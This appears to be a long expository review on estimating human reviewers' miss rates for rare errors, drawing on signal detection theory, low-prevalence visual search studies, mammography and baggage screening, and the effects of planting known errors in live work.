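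The manager faces similar problems with planted errors. An error that no author would make, or one that the reviewer saw last month, is too easy to catch. Errors reused from past documents are more realistic, but a collection of errors that reviewers caught will leave out the ones they tend to miss. Adding errors that customers reported would help fill that gap, much as the mammography researchers included cancers that earlier readers had missed.

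### Combining a large test with a small live sample

With fifty planted errors, the manager can measure one overall miss rate. Measuring ten types of error separately, with 50 of each, would take 500 planted errors, and the manager would need 250,000 documents to keep planted errors at a tenth of the number of natural ones. A blended design avoids this by measuring every type in a large test at 50% prevalence, where errors are easy to provide, and planting a small number in live work to find out how much the hit rate drops between the two settings.

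The drop is easiest to transfer from one type to another on the z scale. Define the offset as

δ = z(H in the test) − z(H in live work)

To see why the same offset might apply to several types, suppose that the evidence from errors of one type has mean μ and standard deviation σ. With a threshold λ, the reviewer's hit rate is Φ((μ − λ) / σ), so z(H) = (μ − λ) / σ. If only the threshold changes between the settings, subtracting one z-score from the other gives

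δ = (λ in live work − λ in the test) / σ

Because the mean μ cancels out, easy and hard types have the same offset, as long as their evidence is equally spread out and the reviewer's threshold moves by the same amount for both. The method doesn't use the false-alarm rate or require detectability to stay fixed. If live conditions also lower μ by the same amount for every type, δ is larger but still the same for all of them.

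Suppose that the reviewer catches 80% of errors in the test but only 30 of the 50 planted in live work, or 60%. The manager wants the live miss rate for another type, which the reviewer catches 90% of the time in the test:

1. The offset is δ = z(0.80) − z(0.60) = 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59.
2. For the other type, z(0.90) = 1.28 in the test, so z(H) in live work is 1.28 − 0.59 = 0.69.
3. The live hit rate is Φ(0.69) = 76%, and the miss rate is about 24%.

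With 50 live errors, the standard error of z(0.60) is about 0.18, so the 95% range for δ is 0.24 to 0.94, and the miss rate could be from about 15% to 37%. That range ignores sampling error in the large test. If the test had 200 errors of each type, including its sampling error would widen the range to about 12% to 41%. The table applies the same offset to other error types and also ignores sampling error in the test.

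| Hit rate in the test | Predicted live miss rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15% | 8% to 24% |
| 90% | 24% | 15% to 37% |
| 80% | 40% | 27% to 54% |
| 60% | 63% | 49% to 75% |

Simpler corrections can give miss rates above 100%. The miss rate doubled from 20% to 40% in the example, but doubling a type's 55% miss rate would give 110%. Adding 20 percentage points to every type's miss rate also fails for types missed more than 80% of the time.

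The mammography results give a real offset to compare with this one. The radiologists' hit rate was 88% in the laboratory and 70% in live work, which gives a δ of 0.65. An offset of that size would raise the miss rate of the manager's reviewer from 20% to 42%. It equals 0.33 per tenfold fall in the odds of a target, the same as in the baggage search for guns and knives. This match is reassuring, though the radiologists' offset also includes the effects of everything else that differed between the laboratory and the clinic.

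The errors planted in live work should be a random sample from the same collection as the test errors. If the manager picks harder ones for live work, the difference in difficulty will become part of δ and carry over to every other type. With random sampling, the reviewer also doesn't need to see the same error twice.

With a live hit rate for each type, the manager can also correct for the mix of types. Suppose the reviewer catches 76 natural errors of a type with a 76% live hit rate, and 37 of a type with a 37% live hit rate. Dividing the catches by the hit rates gives about 100 errors of each type, so the reviewer missed 87 out of 200, or about 44%. This works even if the test contained the two types in different proportions. It doesn't help if the planted errors of a given type are easier to catch than the natural ones.

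### Is the offset the same for every type?

The blended design depends on the assumption that δ is the same for every type. There are several ways for this to be wrong.

Reviewers may stop searching sooner when errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors in both headings and footnotes during the test, but skips half the footnotes in live work. The hit rate for headings stays at 80%, while the hit rate for footnotes falls to 40%. If the manager plants live errors only in headings, δ will be zero and the predicted miss rate for footnotes will be 20%, but the actual rate will be 60%.

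The spread of the evidence can also differ between error types. If a type includes both glaring and nearly invisible errors, its σ may be twice that of the planted type, which halves its offset. A type caught 90% of the time in the test would then have a live miss rate of 16% instead of 24%.

Prevalence may also fall more for some types of error than for others. A test might contain as many reversed clauses as typos, although typos are far more common in ordinary documents. The baggage experiments with metal weapons and bombs suggest that people respond to how common each type of target is, so the offset could be larger for reversed clauses than for typos.

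The mammography study provides weak evidence on this. Evans and colleagues included many types and sizes of tumour and found no sign that the extra misses were limited to particular types or sizes, but with only 15 missed cancers they could not have detected a moderate difference.

To check the assumption, the manager can plant at least two types of error in live work and calculate δ for each. The types should be those whose offsets are most likely to differ, such as errors in headings and in footnotes. The manager can then use one type's offset to predict the live hit rate for the other, and compare the prediction with the measured rate.

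Splitting 50 live errors between two types makes this a poor check. With 25 of each and hit rates near 60%, the two offsets would have to differ by about 0.7, more than the offset in the example, before the manager could be confident that the difference was real. With 100 of each, a difference of 0.35 would be enough. At the manager's natural prevalence, keeping 200 planted errors to a tenth of the natural ones takes 100,000 documents, so the manager would probably have to add them gradually and combine results from several reviewers.

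If the offsets differ, the manager can use the larger one as a cautious estimate for types that nobody has planted in live work. When misses of a type would be especially harmful, planting it and measuring its offset directly is safer.

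## Does low prevalence change only the threshold, or detection as well?

By planting errors in live work, a manager can measure the miss rate without a theory of why people miss more when errors are rare. The first view needs such a theory because it estimates the miss rate by moving the reviewer's operating point down the ROC curve measured in the test. This is valid only if rarity does not change the curve itself.

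Suppose again that the manager's reviewer flags 2% of clean items in ordinary work. With equal variance, the miss rate is 47% if d′ is still 2.12, 59% if it has dropped by 0.3, and 67% if it has dropped by 0.5. The false-alarm rate is 2% in all three cases, so it can't reveal the drop. The second view has the same weakness, because if d′ has dropped, the AUC from the test will overstate how well the reviewer detects errors at work. The other two views avoid the problem by counting misses when errors are rare.

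### The average across experiments

Caruso and colleagues ran the largest meta-analysis of this question. They collected 62 comparisons between low prevalence (1% to 30%) and medium prevalence (40% to 60%) from 29 publications. For each comparison, they divided the differences in threshold and d′ by the standard deviation between people to get an effect size called Hedges' g. They subtracted the low-prevalence value from the medium one, so a negative threshold effect means that people were stricter when targets were rare, and a positive d′ effect means that their detection was worse.

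| | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | −1.80 | −2.14 to −1.46 | −3.50 to −0.10 |
| d′ | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 | −0.66 to 0.92 |

The threshold effect is very large, and the d′ effect isn't statistically significant. But the confidence interval describes the average effect over all such experiments, and the manager has one particular task. The prediction interval is more relevant because it describes where the effect in a new experiment would probably fall, and for d′ it is wide.

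If we assume that d′ has a standard deviation of 0.5 between reviewers, the average effect would raise the corrected miss rate from 47% to 50%, with a confidence interval of 45% to 55% and a prediction interval of about 35% to 65%. So the equal-variance correction could be nearly right on average and still be wrong by more than ten points for a given task.

Caruso and colleagues also found that feedback after every trial increased the threshold effect by 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 1.86), more than half the average effect. Feedback at the end of each block had no reliable influence, but all six estimates for it came from a single publication. The threshold effect also grew by 0.054 (0.013 to 0.096) for each percentage point of difference between the two prevalence levels. Image type, searchers' expertise and time limits did not reliably change the threshold effect, and none of these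 features, including feedback and the prevalence difference, reliably changed the d′ effect.

Feedback makes it harder to predict the threshold from prevalence alone. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that when people judge single items, rarity makes them stricter if they get feedback and more lenient if they don't. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025), Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe had novices and experts pick out blast cells, abnormal white blood cells associated with acute leukaemia. According to Caruso and colleagues, both groups became stricter at low prevalence when they had feedback, and neither shifted significantly without it. A reviewer who rarely hears about missed errors may therefore move the threshold much less than the laboratory average suggests. Live false alarms would show this, which is another reason to prefer them to a predicted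 shift.

The threshold effect may be somewhat exaggerated. Larger, more precise studies found smaller shifts in threshold, but not smaller changes in d′. This could mean that small studies with weak threshold results went unpublished, but Caruso and colleagues think differences between the tasks are a more likely explanation. They could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria, because the rest lacked the necessary data. Most of the low-prevalence conditions were between 2% and 5%, so the manager's 2% is at the low end of that range, and cancer screening at 0.3% is well below it.

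An earlier meta-analysis, *Prevalence in Visual Search* (Horowitz, 2017), covered 37 effects from 13 publications. As Caruso and colleagues describe it, Horowitz also concluded that prevalence shifts the threshold but not d′, and that expertise makes no reliable difference. Horowitz found that the threshold shifted less in searches of simulated baggage and more in searches for simple shapes. Caruso and colleagues could not confirm either difference, and they had too few experiments with shapes for a reliable test. They adjusted for several effects often coming from the same publication, whereas Horowitz described no such adjustment. The two analyses share some experiments, so their agreement about d′ is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent results would be.

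### What an unchanged d′ can hide

It is tempting to conclude that if d′ stayed the same, detectability did too. That follows only if the zROC slope is 1. With intercept a and slope s:

1. z(H) = a + s·z(F)
2. d′ = z(H) − z(F) = a − (1 − s)·z(F)
3. If a and s stay the same and a stricter threshold lowers z(F) by x, then d′ rises by (1 − s)·x.

With a slope of 0.6, d′ should rise when targets become rare. If d′ stays the same, the intercept must have fallen, which means the reviewer has become worse at telling flawed items from clean ones.

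For the manager's reviewer, z(F) falls by 0.77, so d′ should rise by 0.31. If d′ stays at 2.12 instead, the intercept has dropped from 1.61 to 1.30, and the miss rate is 47% rather than the 35% that the first view predicts with this slope. The equal-variance formula also gives 47%, because z(H) equals d′ plus z(F) whatever the slope. The formula therefore gives the right miss rate whenever d′ is the same in both settings. A manager who believes that d′ stays flat should use it, even if confidence ratings from the test show a slope of 0.6.

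In the experiment by Ishibashi and colleagues, for example, the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the two distributions, rose by 0.9 as prevalence fell from 94% to 6%, while d′ stayed the same. On a fixed line with a slope of 0.6, d′ should have risen by 0.45, half as much as the threshold.

The same check can be applied roughly to the meta-analysis. If z(H) and z(F) vary independently between people and by similar amounts, d′ varies about twice as much as the threshold. A threshold effect of −1.80 should then come with a d′ effect of about −0.45. Caruso and colleagues found +0.13. The value −0.45 is well outside their confidence interval but inside the prediction interval, so some tasks may still fit a fixed curve with a shallow slope.

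This inference holds only where the slope is well below 1. Sterchi and colleagues' estimates of 0.5 to 0.6 come from baggage screening, while many of the experiments in the meta-analysis used letters or everyday objects. If the slope in those tasks is close to 1, a flat d′ does mean that detection stays the same at low prevalence.

Some evidence also favours a fixed curve. The slope in Wolfe and Van Wert's experiment matches the one from confidence ratings, and the AUC in VIPER was nearly constant. An AUC from ratings is better evidence than a flat d′ because it doesn't depend on an assumed slope, but the lowest prevalence in VIPER was 10.6%.

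d′ is also very hard to measure when people raise almost no false alarms. In Peltier and Becker's letter search, the hit rate fell from 58% at 50% prevalence to 40% at 10%, and the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate fell from 0.56 to 0.40. The false-alarm rate must therefore have been about 2% at 50% prevalence and at most about 1% at 10%. At 50% prevalence, these rates give a d′ of 2.3. At 10%, d′ is 2.1 if the false-alarm rate was 1% and 2.8 if it was 0.1%, so detectability could have fallen slightly or risen considerably.

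The usual repair for zero false alarms can make this worse. Where they had raw accuracy data, Caruso and colleagues replaced a rate of zero with 1/(2N), where N is the number of clean items. Peltier and Becker's students each saw 27 clean displays at 50% prevalence and 243 at 10%. Under this rule, a student with no false alarms at either level would get a z(F) of −2.09 at 50% prevalence and −2.87 at 10%. That adds 0.8 to d′ at low prevalence without any change in behaviour, and could easily hide a real loss. (Perfect hit rates cause a bias in the other direction when the low-prevalence condition has fewer targets.)

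### Searching less

The most direct evidence that low prevalence changes more than the threshold comes from eye tracking. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) summarises an eye-tracking experiment that Peltier and Becker published in 2016. At 10% prevalence, 76% of the misses involved targets that the searcher had never looked at. People inspected fewer items before declaring that there was no target, and they spent less time on each distractor.

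Their later study with 141 students also suggests that low prevalence changes more than the threshold. At 10% prevalence, students who searched longer before giving up on target-free displays also tended to score higher on hits minus false alarms (correlation 0.79). This doesn't prove that the extra time caused the extra hits, since conscientious students might both search longer and judge better. But a change in the threshold alone doesn't easily explain the correlation, because it would have raised hits and false alarms together.

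The effect also occurs in searches by touch. In *Prevalence effect in haptic search* (2012), a prevalence of 10% raised misses, made the threshold stricter and also lowered d′. The rise in misses was closely associated with a fall in the time people spent searching before giving up.

A standard model of search explains why people might stop earlier. A quick look at the whole display gives each item an activation level, which depends on how much the item stands out and how closely it resembles the target. The searcher then inspects items one by one, starting with the highest activation, and stops when the remaining items are all below a threshold. This threshold falls after a miss and rises after a correct "no target" answer, so the searcher inspects fewer items after each correct "no target" answer. When targets are rare, these answers come in long runs, and searches keep getting shorter.

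In this form the model needs feedback, because a searcher who doesn't know about a miss can't respond to it. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* (Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious, 2022) showed that people adjust their stopping time even without feedback. A program tracked the eyes of 38 students and inserted the target near where they were looking after either two or four seconds. When targets appeared at two seconds rather than four, the students gave up on target-free displays 0.65 seconds sooner. People seem to learn how long a successful search usually takes and stop accordingly. The experiment kept prevalence at 50%, so it doesn't show whether low prevalence would also shift stopping times without feedback.

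If a reviewer stops reading early, a correction based on live false alarms can be badly wrong. Suppose that in ordinary work the manager's reviewer keeps the threshold from the test but reads only half of each document. If flaws and odd-looking clean passages are equally likely to be in either half, the hit rate falls from 80% to 40% and the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 5%. A manager who attributed the fall in false alarms to a stricter threshold would compute a miss rate of 32%, or 27% with a slope of 0.6, when the true rate is 60%.

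Shorter searches don't always do this much damage. In two experiments by Reed and colleagues, radiologists spent 8 to 10 seconds on each normal chest X-ray when they expected 30% of the images to be abnormal, and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected 73% (*An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*). Yet Mallett, Fanshawe and colleagues (2016) note in *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making* that earlier eye-tracking studies of chest X-rays found no difference in accuracy. Perhaps the radiologists used the extra seconds to recheck areas. Reed and colleagues' experiments were also too small to rule out a moderate loss of accuracy.

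### Misses when nobody can quit

Becker and colleagues dispute that early quitting explains the low-prevalence effect. They asked people to look for a T or an L among 24 similar shapes. In the static version, each display stayed up for six seconds. In the dynamic version, shapes drifted across the screen for 24 minutes, with new ones constantly arriving. People pressed a key only when they saw the target, so they could not end a search by answering "no target". If quitting caused most of the extra misses, the low-prevalence effect should have been much smaller in the dynamic version.

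In the first experiment, 193 people contributed data, some at 40% prevalence and others at 10%. The hit rate averaged 48% at 40% prevalence and 44% at 10%, and the drop did not differ significantly between static and moving displays. In the second experiment, people searched for two letters at once. One appeared in 40% of displays and the other in 10%, so half of all displays had a target and overall prevalence gave people no reason to give up sooner. They still found the common letter more often (41% against 37%), and the gap again did not differ significantly between static and moving displays.

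This evidence is weaker than it looks. Judging by the published statistics for the first experiment, the difference between the static and dynamic effects has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, almost as large as the average effect. So the low-prevalence effect could have been several points smaller in the dynamic version without the difference being detectable. People also took part online without eye-tracking, and Becker and colleagues acknowledge that some may have "quit" the moving displays by looking away.

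Becker and colleagues suggest that rarity raises the activation threshold, so fewer shapes seem worth a closer look, whether the searcher moves from place to place or watches shapes drift past. They think low prevalence probably also changes how people judge the shapes they do inspect, but they doubt that this accounts for the whole effect.

The dispute matters less to the manager than to psychologists, because a flaw is missed whether the reviewer skims past it or never reaches its page. The first experiment is at least consistent with poorer detection, because hits fell while Becker and colleagues detected no change in false alarms. But a threshold shift large enough to explain the lost hits might have lowered false alarms by only about 3 points in the static version, and the experiment could have missed a change that small.

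### Two biases that look like one threshold

The view that prevalence changes only the threshold should hold best in a task that requires no search. In *Disentangling prevalence induced biases in medical image decision-making*, Trueblood and colleagues (2021) had 96 students and 19 medical laboratory professionals decide whether a single white blood cell was a blast. *Prevalence induced Biases in Medical Image Decision-making* (Trueblood, 2019) reports that conventional signal-detection analysis gave the familiar result that prevalence changed the threshold but not detectability.

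Trueblood and colleagues then fitted a diffusion model, which uses response times as well as answers. In this model, evidence accumulates from a starting point until it reaches one of two boundaries, "blast" or "not blast". Prevalence could move the starting point towards the more common answer before the person sees the cell, which is a response bias. It could also change the rate at which evidence accumulates, so that the cell itself looks more or less like a blast, which they call a stimulus-evaluation bias.

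To separate the two, they gave each image its own rate of evidence:

rate for image i = u + v·oᵢ

Here oᵢ is a neural network's log-odds that the cell is a blast, v is how strongly those log-odds drive the person's evidence, and u is a constant that changes with prevalence. The students mainly showed a response bias, and the professionals mainly showed a stimulus-evaluation bias. Simulated data in Trueblood (2022), *Behavioral Science Contributions to Medical Image Decision-making*, confirm that signal-detection analysis can't distinguish the two biases, because both appear as a shift in the threshold.

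The constant u adds the same amount for every image, so blasts and normal cells both look less suspicious, but the difference between them stays the same. The result therefore doesn't prove that rarity impairs detection, and a manager could still treat either bias as a move along the curve. The distinction between the two biases matters more for remedies. In the model, a biased starting point has less influence as a person gathers more evidence, so taking longer should help, whereas a biased rate keeps acting for as long as the person looks.

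The professionals, too, saw blasts only at prevalences of 50% and 90%, so their result doesn't establish that a stimulus-evaluation bias causes experts' misses when targets are rare.

### Which tasks suit a threshold correction

Correcting only the threshold is most defensible when the reviewer judges one thing at a glance, such as whether a cropped image shows a blast cell. The reviewer has little to skip, and rarity mainly changes how much evidence they require. Becker and colleagues mention experiments in which the low-prevalence effect persists when items appear in rapid succession, so such tasks still need correcting. The effect may be smaller, though. Eich, Guevara Pinto and Beck (2024), in the conference abstract *The Target Prevalence Effect is Mitigated by Less Resource Demanding Stimuli*, report that it weakens when the images demand less attention.

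The correction is much less suitable for contracts, long programs or scans with many slices, where the reviewer chooses how much to examine. For these, a miss rate computed from a fixed curve is more likely to be too low than too high. The manager can look for signs of this by timing the reviewer on clean documents. If the reviewer takes four minutes per document in the test and two in ordinary work, the fall in false alarms may have little to do with the threshold. The radiologists' viewing times show that faster reading doesn't prove a loss of detection, but it is a good reason to plant some errors in live work.

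Splitting long documents into short passages, each with its own yes-or-no answer, would make the task more like judging a single cell, but it would also make errors rarer. If 2% of documents contain one error each and every document is split into 20 passages, only 0.1% of passages contain an error, which is far below the range used in most of the experiments.

An experiment could settle the matter for written work. Twenty reviewers would each read 200 documents at 50% prevalence and 1,000 at 2%, with errors drawn at random from one collection and no feedback. They would rate their confidence on every document, so that the experimenter could draw a ROC curve at each prevalence and compare hit rates at the same false-alarm rate. The reviewers would then do it all again with new documents in which the program highlights one sentence and asks only about that sentence, which removes the need to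 search. (Half the reviewers should do the highlighted version first.)

If the slope is 0.6 and only the threshold moves, reviewers like the manager's would catch 65% of the errors at 2% prevalence and a 2% false-alarm rate. If d′ stays constant, they would catch 53%. Twenty reviewers would be shown 400 errors at the low prevalence in each version. If reviewers differed as much as Peltier and Becker's students did, the standard error would be about 4 points, small enough to distinguish the two predictions. A lower curve at 2% prevalence in whole documents but not in highlighted sentences would suggest that searching was the problem. If the curve were lower in both, people would be getting worse at judging even the sentences they had read, and a threshold correction would be unsafe for short items too.

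## Does planting errors change how reviewers treat the real ones?

Counting planted errors in live work gives a useful miss rate only if the reviewer would miss the same share of errors with nothing planted. Both the natural-rate design and the blended design assume this. Carry-over is any change that planted items cause in how a reviewer treats real ones. It would usually make the measured miss rate too low, because planting makes errors more common and the reviewer may catch more of them, including real ones, until the planting stops.

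Airports welcome this side effect of threat image projection, but for someone who wants to know the ordinary miss rate, it is a bias.

### Bursts of common targets

The first evidence came from attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Peltier and Becker list seven that Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues made in 2007. The most successful was to insert bursts of trials in which targets were common, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes the procedure. After training on 300 X-ray bags at 50% prevalence, people searched 1,000 bags at 2% prevalence without feedback. Ten times during the search, they got a block of 40 bags, half of which held a target, and learned after each bag whether they had been right.

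When bursts of bags at 50% prevalence were mixed in with ordinary bags at 2%, observers missed no larger a share of the targets in the ordinary bags than in the bursts. They also raised more false alarms, while d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts had apparently shifted their threshold. The bursts added 200 targets to the 20 in the ordinary bags, which raised overall prevalence to about 16%. The miss rate from the ordinary bags alone would therefore be lower than the miss rate of observers working steadily at 2%.

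Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013 with newly trained airport screeners, who reacted in much the same way. Specialists who look for cervical cancer in cell samples did too. According to Chen and Howe, both groups became more lenient during the bursts and in the low-prevalence items that followed, and their d′ also rose.

It is less clear how long the effect lasts. Chen and Howe estimated a few dozen trials, but Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, found no sign of fading. On a phone app for labelling medical images, 803 people judged whether photographs of skin lesions showed melanoma. Each block had 80 images, of which 20% or 50% were melanomas, and gave feedback on every answer or on none. After a 20% block with feedback, people were stricter about calling a lesion melanoma in their next block, and after a 50% block with feedback they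 were more lenient. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next one.

The shift was as large in the second half of the next block as in the first. It also appeared in the 40% of block pairs that were more than two hours apart. The shifts were modest, between 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations, and people chose when to come back. But the sample is large, and the pattern held when Wolfe included the weak performers left out of the main analysis.

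A separate test can therefore affect ordinary work even if the manager plants no errors in that work. Suppose the manager tests the reviewer on Monday at 50% prevalence, with feedback, and then uses the false-alarm rate from Tuesday's ordinary work to correct for the shift in threshold. The reviewer may still be flagging items more readily than usual, which would make the corrected miss rate too low. It is safer to use the false-alarm rate from ordinary work in the weeks before the test.

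### Targets scattered through the work

A manager would scatter the planted errors instead of delivering them in bursts. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports four experiments on this. In the first, 102 students looked for a T among 12 similar letters. Only 10% of the displays contained a T, and the students got no feedback. In one block the experimenters added 50 displays with feedback, either together in the middle (half of them containing a T) or scattered throughout (all containing one). Students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays with either method, and the two worked about equally well.

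In the second experiment, 160 students looked for a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. The 50 planted displays, which the paper calls probes, were scattered among the ordinary ones and showed the two targets in different proportions. Adding them to the 150 ordinary displays also changed how common each target was overall, as the third column shows.

| Share of probes showing this target | Its prevalence without probes | Its prevalence with probes | Gain in hit rate (standard deviations) |
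|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 7.5% | −0.16 (not significant) |
| 20% | 10% | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 10% | 20% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 10% | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 10% | 32.5% | 0.82 |

The target that never appeared in the probes became rarer, because the extra displays did not contain it, and students found it no more often than before. If planting simply made people more alert, they should have found both targets more often.

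The third experiment tracked the eyes of 32 students as they searched 24 shapes. Their hit rate on ordinary displays rose from 68.0% without probes to 75.6% with them, and the share of targets they missed without looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. On target-free displays they inspected about 17 shapes in both conditions, so they were not searching more thoroughly, but their first dozen glances went more often to shapes resembling the commonly probed target. In the other three experiments, students spent 0.1 to 0.2 seconds longer on target-free displays with probes, so longer searching may contribute too.

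In the fourth experiment, about half of the 81 students got no feedback on the probes, so to them the probes looked exactly like ordinary displays. Probes still raised the hit rate, and feedback did not significantly change the gain. The paper concludes that probes work mainly by making targets seem more common.

The size of the gain supports this. In the letter search by Peltier and Becker, z(H) fell by 0.48 for each tenfold fall in the odds of a target. Applying that slope to the change in each target's own prevalence gives predictions for the fourth experiment:

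| Target | Hit rate without probes | Predicted with probes | Measured with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 80% of probes | 70.5% | 78.7% | 78.9% |
| In 20% of probes | 66.9% | 68.8% | 69.9% |

The close match is partly luck, since each measured rate has a standard error of about two points. Still, students seem to have responded to probes as they would to any other targets.

They may not have been thinking about prevalence. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*, distinguish two ways common targets could become easier to find: people may expect them, or may have seen them repeatedly. Probes that keep showing the same letter involve both expectation and repetition. The manager faces carry-over either way, but repetition would matter less if every planted error were different.

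### Planting a rare kind of error

If carry-over depends on how common each type of error is, the manager has to keep planted errors scarce within each type. Suppose that 20 of the 500 natural errors in 25,000 documents are reversed clauses, and the manager plants 50 more reversed clauses. The planted errors equal only a tenth of all the natural errors, but they make reversed clauses three and a half times as common. If the reviewer misses 40% of the planted ones, the slopes from the image-search experiments suggest that the miss rate without planting would be between 46% and 50%.

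Keeping planted reversed clauses to a tenth of the natural ones would take 625,000 documents. It is more practical to plant the 50 and then subtract the expected gain from z(H), as in that calculation. This again relies on an assumed slope, but only over a 3.5-fold change in the odds, compared with a 49-fold change for a test at 50% prevalence.

It is hard to say which errors count as the same type. In the 2007 experiments, as Chen and Howe describe them, people found a rare tool more often when a different tool was common, but a water bottle that appeared in 44% of the displays did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. In the burst experiment, the bursts used different guns and knives from the ordinary bags, yet the benefit carried over. Planted typos might therefore help a reviewer spot other typos but not reversed clauses, though no one has measured this for text.

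### When false alarms rise too

The letter searches produced almost no false alarms with or without probes, so the experimenters could not calculate d′. Chen and Howe used a less clear-cut task. They wanted to replace double reading of mammograms, in which two radiologists read every image and a third settles disagreements. In their alternative, one person read each image and spent the time saved on extra images that all contained a target.

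Students searched noisy grey backgrounds for a faint target that appeared in 4% of the real images, and the extra images raised prevalence to 44%. The target was a letter T in the first experiment and a blurred-edged disc in the second, which resembled a tumour and was easy to confuse with the background. In the second experiment, students found more of the targets, but false alarms nearly tripled to about 20%, and d′ hardly changed. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

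Only seven pairs of students did the double reading, and the two procedures differed in more than the planted images. Their final decision rules also differed, though that can't easily explain the rise in false alarms. The new procedure counted a flag only if the first reader had raised it and one of two reviewers agreed. This is stricter than double reading's two votes out of three, so it should have lowered the false-alarm rate.

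Chen and Howe also told the students that many of the images were fakes, added to make targets more common, because nobody could deceive radiologists about this in a clinic. The students' behaviour changed anyway, so announcing the planting does not remove the carry-over.

### Feedback items in a labelling job

All of these experiments used fairly artificial tasks. Epping, Caplin and colleagues studied planting on a working image-labelling platform, the same app that Wolfe used, in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026). The platform mixes images with known answers into the unlabelled ones, gives people feedback on the known images and scores them on those images.

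The 290 labellers judged whether white blood cells were blasts. They got feedback on a third of the images, for which the correct labels were known. The other two thirds stood for the real work and always contained 20% blasts. The feedback images contained 20% blasts for half the labellers and 50% for the other half. Some labellers answered yes or no, and others gave a probability.

With 20% blasts in the feedback images, labellers missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts in the real work and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the other cells. With 50% blasts, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, and the two error rates were much closer. If d′ had stayed the same and the two rates had become exactly equal, both would have been about 23%. So a manager who measures a miss rate with a balanced set of known items can substantially change the miss rate in the real work.

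The effect may be partly due to the prizes. Labellers competed for up to $30, and only the feedback images counted towards their scores. They couldn't tell which images those were before answering, so the best strategy was to treat every image as if it came from the feedback set. An employer who bases pay on planted errors creates the same incentive.

### Recalibrating individuals and crowds

Epping and colleagues also tried to repair the answers afterwards. Where labellers had given a probability p, they converted it to a corrected probability f(p) with

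ln[f(p) / (1 − f(p))] = α × ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

Here β shifts all of a person's answers up or down, and α spreads them apart or draws them together. Both are estimated from the known images. Any corrected probability above 50% then counts as "blast".

For individuals in the 20% group, recalibration raised the miss rate to 58% and lowered false alarms to about 3%. Epping and colleagues suggest that individual corrections can be unstable because each person sees only a modest number of known images. The formula for an ideal observer offers another explanation. A labeller who misses 37.5% of blasts and raises false alarms on 12.5% of other cells has a d′ of about 1.5. At 20% prevalence, the threshold that gives such a person the most right answers produces 58% misses and 5% false alarms. The recalibration may therefore have worked as designed, by turning cautious human judgements into nearly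 ideal ones, which miss most of the rare targets. This would also explain why recalibration made little difference in the 50% group, whose thresholds were already close to ideal for the images used to calculate the correction.

Results for crowds were very different when Epping and colleagues combined nine judgements of each image. In the 20% group, the combined yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the blasts. Averaging the nine individually corrected probabilities missed about 55%, because the averages were far too low. Of the images with an average between 29% and 43%, roughly three quarters were blasts. Nine people who each lean slightly towards "blast" provide much stronger evidence than one person who does, and an average does not reflect that. Applying the same formula again, to the averages, cut the misses to about 9%, while false alarms stayed near 3%.

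A manager with a single reviewer can't get that benefit, and adding reviewers without recalibrating can increase the miss rate. In data from an earlier experiment, students missed 51% of the blasts at 10% prevalence, and a majority vote of seven missed even more. Voting amplifies the typical voter's tendency, which at that miss rate is to miss a blast slightly more often than catch it.

### Stated, experienced and fed-back prevalence

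Planted items can change what reviewers believe about prevalence. Reviewers may hear a figure from the manager, notice how often they find something, or learn the rate from feedback. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that expectations formed through experience affect a search differently from those that come from instructions.

In Lau and Huang's 2010 experiments with coloured backgrounds, experience affected misses more than cues did. Ishibashi and Kita reached a different conclusion in *Probability cueing influences miss rate and decision criterion in visual searches* (2014). Cues that change from one display to the next may also poorly predict the effect of a standing instruction.

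The labelling platform allows a rough comparison of the effects of experience and feedback. In the balanced group, blasts made up 50% of the images with feedback but only 30% of all images. Based on the slopes from image search, a rise in overall prevalence from 20% to 30% should lower a 37.5% miss rate by only three or four points, leaving misses about twice as common as false alarms. The actual miss and false-alarm rates were closer together than that, so labellers seem to have given extra weight to the images with feedback. However, the prizes encouraged them to do so, and this comparison can't separate the effect of the prizes from that of the feedback.

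### How feedback can reverse the effect

Without feedback, people can even apply a category more broadly when examples of it become rarer. Levari and colleagues reported this in 2018 and named it prevalence-induced concept change. In one of their experiments, people judged whether dots ranging from blue to purple were blue, while the share of blue dots gradually fell from 50% to 6%. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call more of the in-between ones blue. The same shift occurred when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether proposed experiments were unethical. Judging proposed experiments is closer to reviewing documents than any task in the search experiments.

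Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, had people judge whether dots were blue, for 600 dots with feedback and 600 without. In each set, half of the first 200 dots were blue and 10% of the remaining 400 were. Making blue dots rarer made people stricter about what they called blue when they got feedback and more lenient when they didn't. Results were similar when people judged rounded and bumpy shapes.

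The manager's reviewer shows why this might happen. Suppose the reviewer keeps the threshold from the test as prevalence falls from 50% to 2%:

| | At 50% prevalence | At 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of documents flagged | 45% | 11% |
| Share of mistakes that are false alarms | 33% | 96% |

A reviewer who gets feedback learns that nearly all their mistakes are now false alarms, and becomes stricter about what they flag. Without feedback, a reviewer can notice only that they are flagging far fewer documents than before. They may conclude that they have become too strict, and start flagging more.

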